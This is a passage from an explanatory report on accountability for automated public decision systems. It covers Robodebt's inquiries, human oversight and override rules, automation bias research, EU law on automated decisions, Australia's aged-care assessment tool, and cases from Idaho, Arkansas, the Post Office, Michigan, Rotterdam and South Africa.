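In the royal commission's view, the scheme's unfairness and probable illegality were apparent by early 2017, so ignorance was no longer a plausible excuse. Many claimants were complaining, and the Commonwealth Ombudsman was investigating. The anti-corruption body found that Serena Wilson, a deputy secretary at Social Services, intentionally misled that investigation. Alan Tudge, the Minister for Human Services, used information about recipients in the media to discourage criticism, which the royal commission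 called an abuse of power. The scheme continued until November 2019, when the government conceded in the Federal Court that debts based on averaging alone were unlawful.

### What consequences followed

Robodebt did not lack forums. At least six bodies examined some part of it.

| Forum | Question before it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative Appeals Tribunal | Does this person owe this debt? | It repeatedly rejected averaging; the scheme continued |
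| Commonwealth Ombudsman, 2017 | Is the scheme fair and accurate? | It recommended clearer letters and a reassessment of debts |
| Royal commission, 2022–23 | How did the scheme start, and why did it last? | It condemned the scheme and referred individuals to other bodies |
| Australian Public Service Commission, 2024 | Did officials break the code of conduct? | It found that twelve had, but could not punish those who had left |
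| National Anti-Corruption Commission, 2025–26 | Did six people act corruptly? | It found that two had; neither faces prosecution as a result |
| Federal Court, 2019–26 | Are the class action settlements fair? | It approved A$112 million, then up to A$548.5 million |

The tribunal was the forum closest to claimants, and it got the law right, but each ruling settled only one person's debt. The department did not appeal, so it avoided a higher ruling that would have bound it in every other case. As a result, it could lose repeatedly without having to explain the scheme as a whole.

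The first class action settlement had a similar effect in 2021. It compensated people but ended the case before many of the internal documents had come out. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which could compel evidence, received over 958,000 documents and heard 115 witnesses, according to Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). Even so, it found so little direct evidence of events that it had to reconstruct them from emails and briefs. Anyone could check the averaging formula with a pocket calculator, but it was hard to establish who had known that it was unlawful.

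Those documents made possible a new claim for misfeasance in public office, which roughly means that officials harmed people by acting in a way they knew was unlawful, or without caring whether it was. The claim named five senior positions. It never went to trial, because the government agreed to a second settlement that paid more than four times as much compensation as the first. Beach thought misfeasance was hard to prove against individuals but had little doubt that the Commonwealth would have been liable for what its officials did. The compensation therefore comes from public funds, and no court has decided whether any of the five committed misfeasance.

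Most people who had repaid false debts can take a fixed A$1,750 or apply for an individual assessment, which may pay much more. Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement* (updated October 2026) schedules the fixed payments for October 2026 to March 2027 and the first individual payments for mid-2028. Some claimants will have waited more than a decade. SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the government's total cost at over A$2.4 billion. That matches the sum of the unlawful debts and the two settlements, so it seems to include about A$1 billion that the government demanded but never collected.

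Individuals faced far less. In July 2023 the royal commission referred six people to the anti-corruption body in a sealed chapter. In June 2024 that body declined to investigate, arguing that it was unlikely to find significant new evidence and could not impose a sanction anyway, as IDM's *Anti-Corruption Commission won't pursue Robodebt referrals* reports. Its inspector then found that its commissioner had committed misconduct by failing to remove himself fully from the decision, according to The Conversation's *In failing to probe Robodebt, Australia's anti-corruption body fell at the first*. Only after that finding did the body begin to investigate.

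The NACC's report, published on 11 March 2026, found that Withnell and Wilson had engaged in serious corrupt conduct but made no such finding against the other four, including Morrison. The NACC did not refer the two to prosecutors because there was too little admissible evidence. Criminal courts cannot use key admissions that they made during the investigation. Bovens's elements can therefore conflict, since the investigators got better explanations in a way that weakened the consequences. Independent Australia's *NACC's non-public 'Robodebt Six' hearings failed us all* objects that the hearings were also private. This was partly to protect possible prosecutions, though politicians in New South Wales have still been convicted after a similar body held public hearings.

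Two forums also disagreed about the minister. Kylie Kilgour, who led the anti-corruption investigation, did not accept that Morrison should have realised the Cabinet proposal was misleading. The World Socialist Web Site (2026), a harsh critic of her report, quotes the passage. Morrison (2026) says in *Statement regarding NACC rejection of Robodebt Royal Commission findings regarding Morrison conduct* that her findings clear him of misleading Cabinet. The forums were partly answering different questions, since a minister can neglect his duties without being corrupt. But they also disagreed about whether he was entitled to trust the document in front of him.

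Australia had assigned responsibility in advance. Its Cabinet Handbook expected ministers to take full responsibility for the accuracy of advice that went to Cabinet under their names. It still took eight years to get a public judgement on whether the minister had met that duty, and the next body to look at the matter reached a different view.

### Did automation cause the failure?

IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the royal commission as calling the removal of "the human element" a key factor in the harm. Under the older system, the department's computers found about 300,000 discrepancies a year, and staff investigated only the 20,000 or so that looked most serious. The automated scheme could reportedly send 20,000 notices in a week. Without automation, the government could not have achieved the promised savings, and the proposal would have had little appeal. A caseworker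 who had to ring an employer might also have noticed that a man with a false debt had lost his job in December.

But officials had the warning from their lawyers before the scheme existed, and none of the methods they used to avoid questions required a computer. They left averaging out of a Cabinet document, misled colleagues and the Ombudsman, and did not appeal tribunal defeats. The Westminster Tradition's podcast interview *Kylie Kilgour, Deputy Commissioner at the NACC* attributes the corrupt conduct to four factors that a paper-based scheme could also have had: ignorance of the law, failure to work with lawyers, rushed timelines and pressure from seniors.

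Most plausibly, officials caused the failure and kept it going, while automation made it enormous and kept claimants away from anyone who could stop it. Davies's term fits the letters well, because a recipient who didn't reply was given a debt without anyone having to decide that it was real. It is less clear that officials wanted automation for that reason. The evidence supports saving money as the motive.

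Automation also made part of accountability easier. Because one formula had produced all the debts, the government could cancel them as a group, and a court could treat them as a single wrong. If hundreds of caseworkers had each misjudged their own files, claimants would have had to dispute hundreds of thousands of debts separately, and many of the errors would never have been discovered.

Better accountability rules may not remove the pressures that produced Robodebt. Carney argues in *Access to Welfare Justice after the Robodebt Royal Commission* that the reforms since then protect individual rights better but do little about the structural reasons governments adopt harmful automation. A government that wants large savings quickly will still have a reason to avoid seeking further legal advice.

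The lawyers in 2014 objected to a method they could read and compare with the law. If the department had instead bought a model trained on thousands of old files to predict overpayments, the model might have relied on something close to averaging without anyone having written that down. The lawyers would have needed test results before they could object, and it would have been much harder to contradict a minister who said he had trusted his department's advice.

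## Human oversight and the power to override

Institutions usually respond to worries about automated mistakes by putting a person somewhere in the process. Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person is meant to monitor, check or correct an automated system. The power to override is the legal and technical ability to replace the system's result with another. An institution can have one without the other. A caseworker may have to check every score but be unable to change any, or may be allowed to change any score but never have time to read the file.

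### What makes oversight effective

In the benefit example, the caseworker sees a default of £150 on her screen. To correct it, she needs information (the payslips or a note from the employer), time to read it, and enough competence to recognise a late payday. She also needs the authority to restore the £600 herself, and she must be no worse off for using it. If her manager makes her justify each change but never asks about the defaults she accepts, she will learn to accept them.

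Four of these conditions may achieve very little without the fifth. HMRC's staff had the authority to leave a family's child benefit in place, but after managers dropped the payroll check, staff lacked the information to use that authority well. Their role came close to a formal sign-off, in which someone approves a result they cannot properly examine.

It is hard to tell from outside whether officials are reviewing a system's results or just signing them off. If they change only 1% of the results, the system may be very good, or the officials may have stopped checking. Airports test their screeners with software that occasionally inserts a fake image of a weapon into the X-ray of a real bag, and supervisors count how many the screeners spot. A benefits agency could test its officials in the same way by adding files with known errors to their queue.

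### How people respond to a system's advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated recommendation despite available evidence against it. Psychologists who studied cockpits in the 1990s found that it takes two forms. A pilot may miss a fault because no alarm went off, or may act on a false alarm even though other instruments contradict it. Similarly, a caseworker may miss a problem because she never opens files the system hasn't flagged, or may cut a benefit on the system's recommendation even though the claimant's payslips show that the recommendation is wrong.

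Officials can also show selective adherence, which means accepting a system's advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. For instance, an official might trust a high fraud score for an immigrant but question the same score for someone else. That official could have an ordinary override rate and still make the system's results less fair.

Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for both tendencies in three Dutch experiments published in 2022. Participants made decisions about teachers' contracts after seeing a prediction about the teachers and other evidence that contradicted it. Some were told that the prediction came from an algorithm, and others that it came from a human expert. In the first experiment, the 605 participants gave the algorithm's advice no more weight than the expert's. The second, with 904 people, had the same result but also found selective adherence to both kinds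 of advice. The third, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither tendency. It took place shortly after a scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had wrongly accused thousands of families, many from immigrant backgrounds, of childcare benefit fraud. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suspect that the scandal had made civil servants more alert to discrimination.

These results are weaker evidence against automation bias than they look. The experiments compared an algorithm with an expert, so people who relied too heavily on both would have produced the same result.

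In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined 370 measured effects from 106 experiments, dated 2020 to mid-2023, to test whether people and AI do better together than either does alone. People with AI outperformed people without it by 0.64 standard deviations, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone by 0.23. Working together improved on the people's results by 0.46 where people were better than the AI, and worsened the AI's results by 0.54 where the AI was better. Most of the experiments predate today's language models, and they measured average performance, so they provide little evidence about rare disasters.

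In a more recent experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, 1,400 professionals in Germany and Italy made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from an AI system. Some used a system designed to be fair, and others used one that discriminated. Participants were equally likely to follow either, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Decisions made with the fair system were less biased by gender, though participants' own preferences still affected them. In interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness. This suggests that instructions and incentives are as much of a problem as attention, since overseers will not correct what they do not see as their job to correct.

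It is uncertain how much training helps people resist bad AI advice. In a 2025 trial in Pakistan, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues gave 44 doctors advice from a chatbot on six written cases. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, including how to judge its output. For half of them, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored about 73% for their diagnostic reasoning, against 85% for the others. The trial had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the course helped, but bad advice still lowered trained doctors' scores considerably.

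### When review adds errors

A reviewer can correct a wrong result but can also spoil a correct one. Let $e$ be the share of the system's results that are wrong, $d$ the share of those errors that the reviewer catches and corrects, and $f$ the share of correct results that the reviewer wrongly changes. The error rate after review is

$$e(1-d) + (1-e)f$$

Suppose an AI system is wrong in 5% of cases, and reviewers catch 30% of its errors but wrongly change 2% of its correct results. Of 10,000 decisions, 500 start out wrong. The reviewers fix 150 of these errors and introduce 190 new ones, which leaves 540 wrong decisions, or 5.4%. Review has made the agency slightly less accurate, even though the reviewers regularly catch mistakes.

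| System's error rate | Errors caught | Correct results spoiled | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 30% | 2% | 5.4% |
| 5% | 60% | 2% | 3.9% |
| 5% | 30% | 0.5% | 4.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 2% | 15.6% |
| 1% | 30% | 2% | 2.7% |

Review reduces errors only if $d/f$ is greater than $(1-e)/e$, where $d$ is the chance that a reviewer changes a wrong result, $f$ is the chance that she changes a correct one, and $e$ is the system's error rate. She has to be more than 19 times as likely to change a wrong result as a correct one if the error rate is 5%, and more than 99 times as likely if it is 1%. Reviewers who reduce errors in an inaccurate system can therefore add errors to a more accurate one, which fits the pattern that Vaccaro and her colleagues found.

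But the formula counts every error equally. Suppose that 50 of the 500 original errors are severe, such as sending a dying patient to the back of a queue, and that each does 20 times as much harm as a minor one. Count a minor error as one unit of harm. If the reviewers fix 150 errors, including 45 severe ones, and make 190 minor ones of their own, the number of errors rises from 500 to 540, but the harm falls from 1,450 units to 635.

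This defence of the override depends on severe errors being easier to notice than small ones. They often are when the reviewer has met the person. A nurse who has watched a man fail to lift a cup doesn't need statistics to doubt a score that rates him as independent. The defence is much less convincing when the reviewer sees only the data that the system used. An institution could also limit the damage by letting staff override only results that seem seriously wrong, which would lower $f$ while keeping most of the important corrections.

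An agency can also use records of overrides to find faults in the system. If forty assessors independently reject the system's result for patients with the same disease, the system probably has a fault, and the agency can fix it, which also helps patients whose assessors did not object.

### Whether oversight rules protect flawed systems

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, has made the best-known case against relying on human oversight. In a 2022 article he examined 41 policies that prescribe it for government algorithms. He argued that most people cannot do what these policies ask, because they judge algorithms' mistakes poorly and let their own biases affect which results they change. The policies also make matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty or controversial system by pointing to the official who checks it. When something goes wrong, that official takes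 the blame for a failure they had little control over.

Evidence from Allegheny County suggests that Green is too pessimistic about trained staff who have independent information, though it does not refute him. A technical fault in the county's child-welfare model gave call workers some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found in 2020 that the workers were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even where rejecting it needed a supervisor's approval. The workers had information that the score left out, from the callers' accounts and the families' records. Many laboratory participants have no such advantage.

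One can also accept Green's argument and keep the override, since removing overseers who fail to fix a bad system doesn't fix it either. Green objects to treating their presence as a reason to adopt the system. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all and produce evidence that its form of oversight works. He also wants the public to be able to review and approve this justification before the system starts. This would put the burden on the people who choose the system, but it would be slow, and it depends on honest submissions, which the officials behind Robodebt did not always provide.

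### What EU law counts as human involvement

European Union law contains two of the most important rules of the kind Green criticises. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based "solely" on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right does not apply if the person explicitly consents, if a contract requires such a decision or if a law authorises it. With consent or a contract, the person can still demand human intervention and contest the decision. An authorising law must contain suitable safeguards.

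Article 22 of the GDPR applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing, so if a clerk's signature counted as human involvement, any company could avoid the rule by having a clerk sign each decision. European data protection authorities therefore said in guidance adopted in 2018 that human involvement has to be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data. The guidance covers most of the conditions for effective oversight, but it doesn't address what happens to staff who use their authority too often.

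In December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit-scoring agency. A bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it had only calculated a probability and that the bank had made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise there would be a gap in the applicant's legal protection, since the bank could say that its employee had decided and might not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

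Under the judgment, a score's actual influence on a decision matters more than who formally makes it. In the benefit example, an agency whose caseworkers accept almost every default of £150 would find it hard to argue that the software merely informs them. How strongly a lender or an agency has to rely on a score for the judgment to apply is still a matter of degree that courts must settle case by case.

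Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of "high-risk" AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the results correctly, disregard or reverse them, and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

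How to test compliance is an open question. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) contrasts using a checklist with testing whether the overseer actually catches errors. A checklist might include whether someone has warned the overseer about trusting the system too much and whether there is a stop button. Checklists are easy to apply and predictable, but the 44 doctors in Pakistan could have satisfied a good part of one. Testing whether overseers catch errors would require estimating something like $d$ and $f$, which may differ between a laboratory and a busy office.

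The AI Act also leaves out some systems that the GDPR covers. Its preamble excludes software that only carries out rules written entirely by people, so a simple averaging formula like Robodebt's would probably fall outside Article 14. Article 22 of the GDPR applies to automated decisions of any kind.

### Australia's aged-care assessments

Australia's government planned to let aged care assessors override its software, but then removed most of that power. Since 1 November 2025, software has determined how much public funding older people receive for home care under the Support at Home programme. An assessor interviews the person and enters the answers into the Integrated Assessment Tool. One algorithm then assigns one of eight funding levels, ranging from A$10,731 to A$78,106 a year, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. Hindustan Times' *Australia’s aged care algorithm is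 under fire. At last, someone’s listening* puts the effect of a one-level mistake at between A$5,300 and A$20,000 a year. At the top of the scale, that is about four hours of care a week, researcher Hal Swerissen told SBS.

Australia's national audit office (ANAO) describes the tool as rule-based in *Aged care single assessment system*. Internal papers that the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing (2026) released under freedom-of-information law describe three layers in the classification algorithm. It considers what a person can do, then how far their needs are already being met, and then "compounding factors" that make a case more complex. Legal rules set out the first two layers but do not include the regression equations that make up the third. An official wrote in October 2025 that outside experts could examine the algorithm because it was "not a black box model".

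#### From the trial to the limits on override

The department tried out the assessment questions for three months from April 2023 and collected 22,002 assessments. It then asked the consultancy Taylor Fry to judge whether the data were good enough to build a classification system. The reviewers assumed that the system would at first run alongside human funding decisions, and called it prudent to let it operate for a period before it affected anyone's funding. They said their review did not cover whether it could replace the human decision-maker. They also found gaps in the data. Assessors had used the questionnaires on incontinence and depression in fewer than 3% of cases, probably because few people met the criteria for them, and had rarely used the cognition tests in the first half of the trial.

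Taylor Fry had understood that substantial testing would come first and inform how much of the decision to leave to people. But according to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, officials told a Senate inquiry that the government had decided in the lead-up to its 2024–25 budget to remove the override. The change took effect with the new programme in November 2025. Two months earlier, the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *What if the computer is wrong?* (2025), prompted by one man's complaint, had urged agencies to be willing to check automated decisions.

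Under the new instructions, assessors could still override the tool to recommend residential care or certain short-term services, such as end-of-life care, but they could not move someone from one level of ongoing home support to another. A human official, called a delegate, still formally makes each funding decision, but the law requires delegates to follow the prescribed criteria, so they have to approve whatever level the tool produces. According to its papers, the department also planned to monitor overrides regularly. If assessment organisations used them outside the guidance, the department would raise this through contract management, though it promised a "supportive and educational approach".

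The department argues that people with similar needs should get similar funding. Money for aged care is limited, and a sympathetic assessor who adds a level for one client leaves less for clients whose assessors are stricter. This is the usual argument for fixed rules, and it is a serious one. The department also points out that assessors exercise clinical judgement when they answer the tool's questions. But an assessor's judgement helps only if the tool has a question about what she noticed. An assessor who can't change the result may also be tempted to change the answers, which would bring back the inconsistency in a form that is harder to detect.

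#### Complaints and reviews

A person who disagrees with the result has 28 days to ask the department to reconsider it. Liao reports in *Aged care assessment tool gets an escalation pathway* that there have been 989 requests for review since the tool became mandatory, compared with 170 in all of 2024–25 under the old system. By early June 2026 the department had finalised 606 of them. It upheld 92 decisions and changed or set aside 132. People withdrew another 215 requests, and 102 had no legal standing. The published categories do not account for the remaining 65.

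The department changed 59% of the 224 decisions that it either upheld or changed. This rate can't be applied to all results, because people with good reason to complain are more likely to do so. The department completed more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25, and at a similar pace fewer than 1% of people would have asked for a review. That low share doesn't show that the tool is accurate, because many people would not have known enough about how it scored them to tell whether they had a case.

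Some of the apparent errors were severe. According to SocialMag, one family told the Ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months. In June the government created a priority pathway for people with motor neurone disease because the tool had repeatedly underestimated the urgency of their cases. An assessor who met such a patient would almost certainly see the urgency. Letting assessors override the tool would have helped these patients individually, and the pattern of overrides might have revealed the fault sooner.

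The Medical Republic's *DoHDA blames humans if algorithm gets SAH assessment wrong* reports that Monique Ryan, an independent MP, said the department had "missed the point" by blaming assessors for the tool's mistakes. The assessors had no power to change the results, so they were serving as a moral crumple zone, taking the blame for errors they could not correct.

#### The Ombudsman's report and the responses

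The Ombudsman, Iain Anderson, published the results of a six-month investigation on 26 October 2026. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports his finding that the department had administered the system unreasonably. He found that the department had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, which called for automated decisions to be explained and for a body to audit them. The department had cited the 2023 trial and the 200,000 later assessments as evidence for the tool, but Anderson said the trials and consultations involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. According to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care algorithm unfair*, he also found that the department had not checked whether all assessors had the required clinical qualifications.

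Anderson said that without more transparency the tool was a "technological black box", apparently contradicting the official who had said the opposite a year earlier. Both descriptions are defensible. Experts could read the formula if they had it, but the department did not publish information about the classification algorithm until 6 October 2026, and Anderson thought it unclear whether outsiders could use that information to reproduce results.

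The investigation did not test the tool's clinical accuracy or establish how often it gets a result wrong. Some coverage makes this unclear. Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*, for example, reports that Anderson called many of the results inappropriate, but his findings concern the law, the explanations and the checks around the tool. In the terms of the review model, nobody has published $e$, let alone $d$ or $f$, so the evidence can't show whether an override would reduce the total number of mistakes. The better argument for an override rests on severe cases, and Anderson's main recommendation fits it. He wants delegates to be able to substitute their own decision when a result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's best interests, which is narrower than letting them choose a level freely.

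The department only noted that recommendation. It pointed to an escalation process, introduced in July, that lets assessors refer complex cases. Liao describes this process as a way to change the tool's inputs while the algorithm still decides the funding, and Anderson doubted that it was enough. The government also expects to open a review route for exceptional circumstances in January 2027. It has commissioned an independent review of both algorithms, due in the first half of 2027.

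A bill from Anne Ruston, the opposition's health spokeswoman, would let qualified assessors change the tool's results. It passed the Senate but stalled when the governing Labor Party moved to shut down debate, according to Aged Care Insite. By late November, a Senate committee had also called for immediate changes to the law. HeadTopics' *Senate Report Calls for Human Override of Support at Home Algorithms* describes an interim report with 19 recommendations, including one to let humans intervene at the point of assessment, before a person has to appeal. Sam Rae, the aged-care minister, defended the government's spending on care and blamed the delays on providers' limited capacity.

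He has a point about capacity. More than 106,000 people were waiting for their approved level of help at the end of June 2026, and an override would not create more carers. It could lengthen the queue if assessors used it mostly to raise people's funding. The independent review could find out how assessors would use an override by having them record the level they would have chosen, without acting on it. Other clinicians could then judge the disagreements without knowing which answer came from the tool.

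## Auditing systems and challenging decisions

An audit of Australia's aged-care tool could establish how often it is wrong, because an audit examines many decisions. But an older person given a low funding level without explanation needs to get the decision in her case changed. Contestability is her practical ability to do that.

An institution can audit its systems well but handle challenges to individual decisions badly, or the reverse. A system that is right in 99% of cases may pass an audit and still leave a claimant without her rent money. An Australian tribunal repeatedly cancelled individual Robodebt debts, but the scheme continued.

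### What an audit needs

Suppose an auditor wants to know why the welfare agency cut a woman's benefit from £600 to £150 in April. The auditor needs the data as they stood on the day of the decision, because the woman's employer may have corrected its payroll afterwards. The auditor also needs the software version and threshold used at the time, the score, and a record of anything an official changed. If the agency has overwritten any of these, nobody can rerun the decision.

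An auditor needs the code to find the cause of mistakes, such as a badly written rule, and the case files to count the people harmed. If the model is too complex to read, even full access only lets her test its behaviour from outside. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that this makes individual decisions harder to justify or contest.

An audit also needs a standard to test the system against. Robodebt's software did the calculation its designers intended, so it would have passed an audit against its specification but failed one against social security law. Finally, the auditor needs the skill to find problems and the independence to publish them.

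The testing can be cheap. If a share $q$ of decisions contains a fault, the chance that a random sample of $n$ files includes at least one of them is

$$1-(1-q)^n$$

A fault that affects one decision in 200 has a 39% chance of appearing in a random sample of 100 files and a 95% chance in a sample of 600. Small audits therefore often miss faults that affect only people with a rare disease. In Michigan's unemployment system, by contrast, 93% of the fraud findings in one large review were wrong. An official who properly checked two of those findings, chosen at random, would have had a 99.5% chance of finding at least one error.

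### What a challenge needs

To challenge a decision, a person needs notice of it, reasons specific enough to answer, and a hearing before someone who can change the result. Often the person also needs the institution to wait until after the hearing to act. In *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970), the US Supreme Court required notice and an evidentiary hearing before the government cuts off welfare. The Contrarian's *The Algorithm Said No*, an opinion piece, argues that agencies now provide this protection in form but not in substance, because they send a reason code that nobody can contest and hear the appeal after the harm is done.

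In the benefit case, a notice that gives the reason as "change in earnings" is accurate but useless to the woman. If it instead listed the two wage payments the software had counted for April, she would know to send her payslips. If the agency keeps paying her £600 in the meantime, it will also keep paying some people who turn out to be ineligible, and it may never recover that money.

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant shows how an appeal can achieve almost nothing. The grant pays R370 a month to adults with little or no income. Automated checks search government databases for each applicant and obtain from the bank the amount the applicant received that month. Anyone who received more than R624 is refused. These checks apply fixed rules, although Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) treats the case as a warning about AI.

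A high failure rate on appeal is not evidence that the first decisions were right if the appeal repeats the original check on the same data. For example, if an unemployed man applying for the SRD grant received R700 from his cousins towards a funeral, the bank check would count it as income. He could appeal, but the regulations did not let applicants submit new evidence, so the appeal would consider the same R700. *SRD grant battle reaches Supreme Court of Appeal* (Roberts, 2026) reports that, according to the organisations that sued the government, 99% of appeals fail.

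In *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (2025), the Pretoria High Court ruled against the government on most points. Both sides accepted that the databases were unreliable, and the judge thought it absurd to expect applicants to keep the state's records up to date. He found the automated bank check unfair because it ignored why money had arrived and whether relatives shared the account. The government conceded that the appeal process was too narrow. But it defended the bank check as the most reliable proof of income available for a grant on this scale, and warned that counting only regular income would raise the cost to as much as R60 billion a year. The judge replied that the state may not save money by using its checks to exclude eligible people.

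The government has appealed these findings. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026 and reserved judgment, according to allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant*.

### Three sources of opacity

The South African rules were at least public. Outsiders often can't see how a system works, and *How the machine ‘thinks’* (Burrell, 2016) distinguishes three reasons. A company or government may keep the system secret. People may lack the technical knowledge to understand it. Or a learned model may be so complex that even an expert who can see every number in it can't explain its decisions. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that Burrell wanted to separate these reasons because they need different remedies. For example, a court order can end secrecy but can't make a neural network easier to understand.

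#### Secrecy in Idaho

Idaho used a formula to set Medicaid budgets for people with developmental disabilities who live at home. When budgets fell in 2011, the state refused to explain the formula, calling it a trade secret. The families sued in 2012, and the court made the state hand over the formula, which was a spreadsheet. According to the American Civil Liberties Union, which brought the case, the state had fitted the formula to past cases after throwing out about two thirds of the records as unreliable. In 2016 a federal judge held that the formula produced arbitrary results and violated the families' constitutional right to due process.

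The formula counts as AI only under a very broad definition. It was a simple statistical model that an expert could read and criticise once the state disclosed it.

#### Lack of technical knowledge in Arkansas

In Arkansas, nurses used to decide how many hours of home care a disabled person received. The state replaced their judgement with a fixed-rule algorithm, and nearly half of beneficiaries had their care cut sharply in 2016, according to *Push and Pushback in Contesting AI* (2026). The nurses who carried out the assessments could not tell patients why their hours had fallen.

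Through discovery, the stage of a lawsuit at which each side must give the other its evidence, lawyers found that the algorithm allowed too few hours and failed to account for certain conditions. Colin Lecher reported in The Verge in 2018 that a software supplier had coded cerebral palsy wrongly, which affected hundreds of people. That mistake came out because a competent person finally had a reason to look. A state judge stopped the system the same year, about two years after the cuts, but on the ground that the state had not properly notified the public of the change.

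#### Secrecy and lack of knowledge at the Post Office

Horizon, the accounting software that Fujitsu supplied to Britain's Post Office from 1999, did not use AI. When it showed a shortfall in a branch's accounts, the Post Office demanded the money from the subpostmaster who ran the branch. Courts convicted more than 900 subpostmasters between 1999 and 2015, mostly in prosecutions that the Post Office brought itself.

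English law made the software hard to question. Until Parliament changed the rule in 1999, prosecutors using computer evidence had to show the computer was working properly. Afterwards, courts presumed it was unless the defence produced some evidence to the contrary. The change was meant to save the time wasted on proving that every ordinary device was reliable. But to rebut the presumption, a subpostmaster needed Fujitsu's records of known errors, and without those records she could not easily show a court why she should have them.

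Computer Weekly published the stories of seven subpostmasters in 2009, and forensic accountants working for the Post Office reported defects in its Horizon accounting software in 2013. The High Court did not rule on the software's reliability until December 2019, in a case with 555 claimants. It found that bugs could cause false shortfalls and that Fujitsu staff could alter branch accounts remotely without the subpostmaster knowing. Parliament overturned hundreds of remaining convictions by statute in 2024, and in January 2025 the Ministry of Justice began consulting on the legal presumption that computers work correctly.

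#### A readable system that nobody checked in Michigan

Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, its automated fraud system, in October 2013. The system used logic trees, which are branching sets of fixed rules, according to Justia's *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023). If a claimant didn't return a questionnaire within ten days, or ticked certain answers, the software recorded fraud. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) describes how claimants then faced penalties of up to four times the benefits they had received, and deductions from their wages and tax refunds, without a hearing beforehand. The agency had sent many of the questionnaires to online accounts that people no longer checked.

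Burrell's categories fit MiDAS only loosely. Claimants could not see the rules, but officials could, and any of them would have understood that an unanswered questionnaire doesn't prove fraud. The agency stopped automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. The review that produced the 93% figure covered more than 22,000 decisions and came out at the end of 2016, three years after the launch. In IEEE Spectrum in 2018, Robert Charette gave figures from a fuller review. The software had made about 40,000 findings alone, and 85% of them were wrong. A person had played some part in about 22,600 others, and 44% of those were wrong. Staff may have handled different kinds of cases, so the difference between the error rates doesn't measure how much they helped, but their involvement was clearly a poor safeguard.

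The litigation took much longer. The agency agreed to reforms in 2017. In 2023 a divided federal appeals court sharply criticised the system but spared the agency's leaders a jury trial (Ferguson, 2023, *Mich. Staffers Not Liable For Unemployment Fraud Error*). A separate class action ended in 2024 with US$20 million for about 3,000 people. About 40,000 people were wrongly accused, according to University of Michigan (2024).

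#### Complexity in Rotterdam

The logic of those four systems was simple enough for an expert to read. The model Rotterdam used from 2017 to 2021 to score welfare recipients for fraud risk was too complex for that. It combined 315 facts about each person through 500 decision trees. One tree is easy to follow, but nobody can work out the combined effect of 500 by reading them.

The news organisations Lighthouse Reports and WIRED obtained the model from the city and tested it by changing one fact at a time. In 2023 they reported that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The city had stopped using the model in 2021 after its own audit office criticised it.

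| System | Kind | Main obstacle | How people found the fault | Time to an authoritative finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idaho budgets | Simple statistical formula | Secrecy | Court-ordered disclosure | About 5 years |
| Arkansas home care | Fixed rules | Technical knowledge | Discovery in a lawsuit | About 2 years |
| Horizon | Conventional accounting software | Secrecy and technical knowledge | Journalists, accountants, then a trial | About 20 years |
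| MiDAS | Fixed rules | Nobody checked | Complaints, lawsuits and a state review | About 3 years |
| Rotterdam fraud score | Learned model | Complexity | City auditors, then tests by journalists | About 4 years |

Five cases are too few to show which obstacle is worst, but complexity did not cause the longest delay. Complexity is also partly a choice. *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem* (2026) argues that a decision-maker chooses how opaque its algorithm will be, that readable models often perform nearly as well as opaque ones, and that useful disclosure is often possible even when a model is hard to explain. An agency that benefits from not having to explain its decisions is therefore a poor judge of whether it could explain them.

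Access to the automated system seems to matter a great deal when people challenge its decisions in court. *Beyond Explanation* (2026) classifies the Robodebt, Michigan, Idaho and Arkansas cases as ones in which challengers got both full access and a remedy, while those who challenged Indiana's automated welfare system got neither. But Californians cut off from unemployment payments by a fraud filter won without any access, and a strong case may help challengers get access as well as a remedy.

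### What language models add

Michigan is using AI again, this time for food aid. Route Fifty's *Michigan’s use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026) reports that the state's software for reading case files runs on Vertex AI, Google's platform for generative AI and machine learning. An investigator of MiDAS could find the rule in the code that treated an unanswered questionnaire as fraud. If an agency uses a language model to make recommendations, it can prompt the model to explain them, but the explanation may not match how the model produced them.

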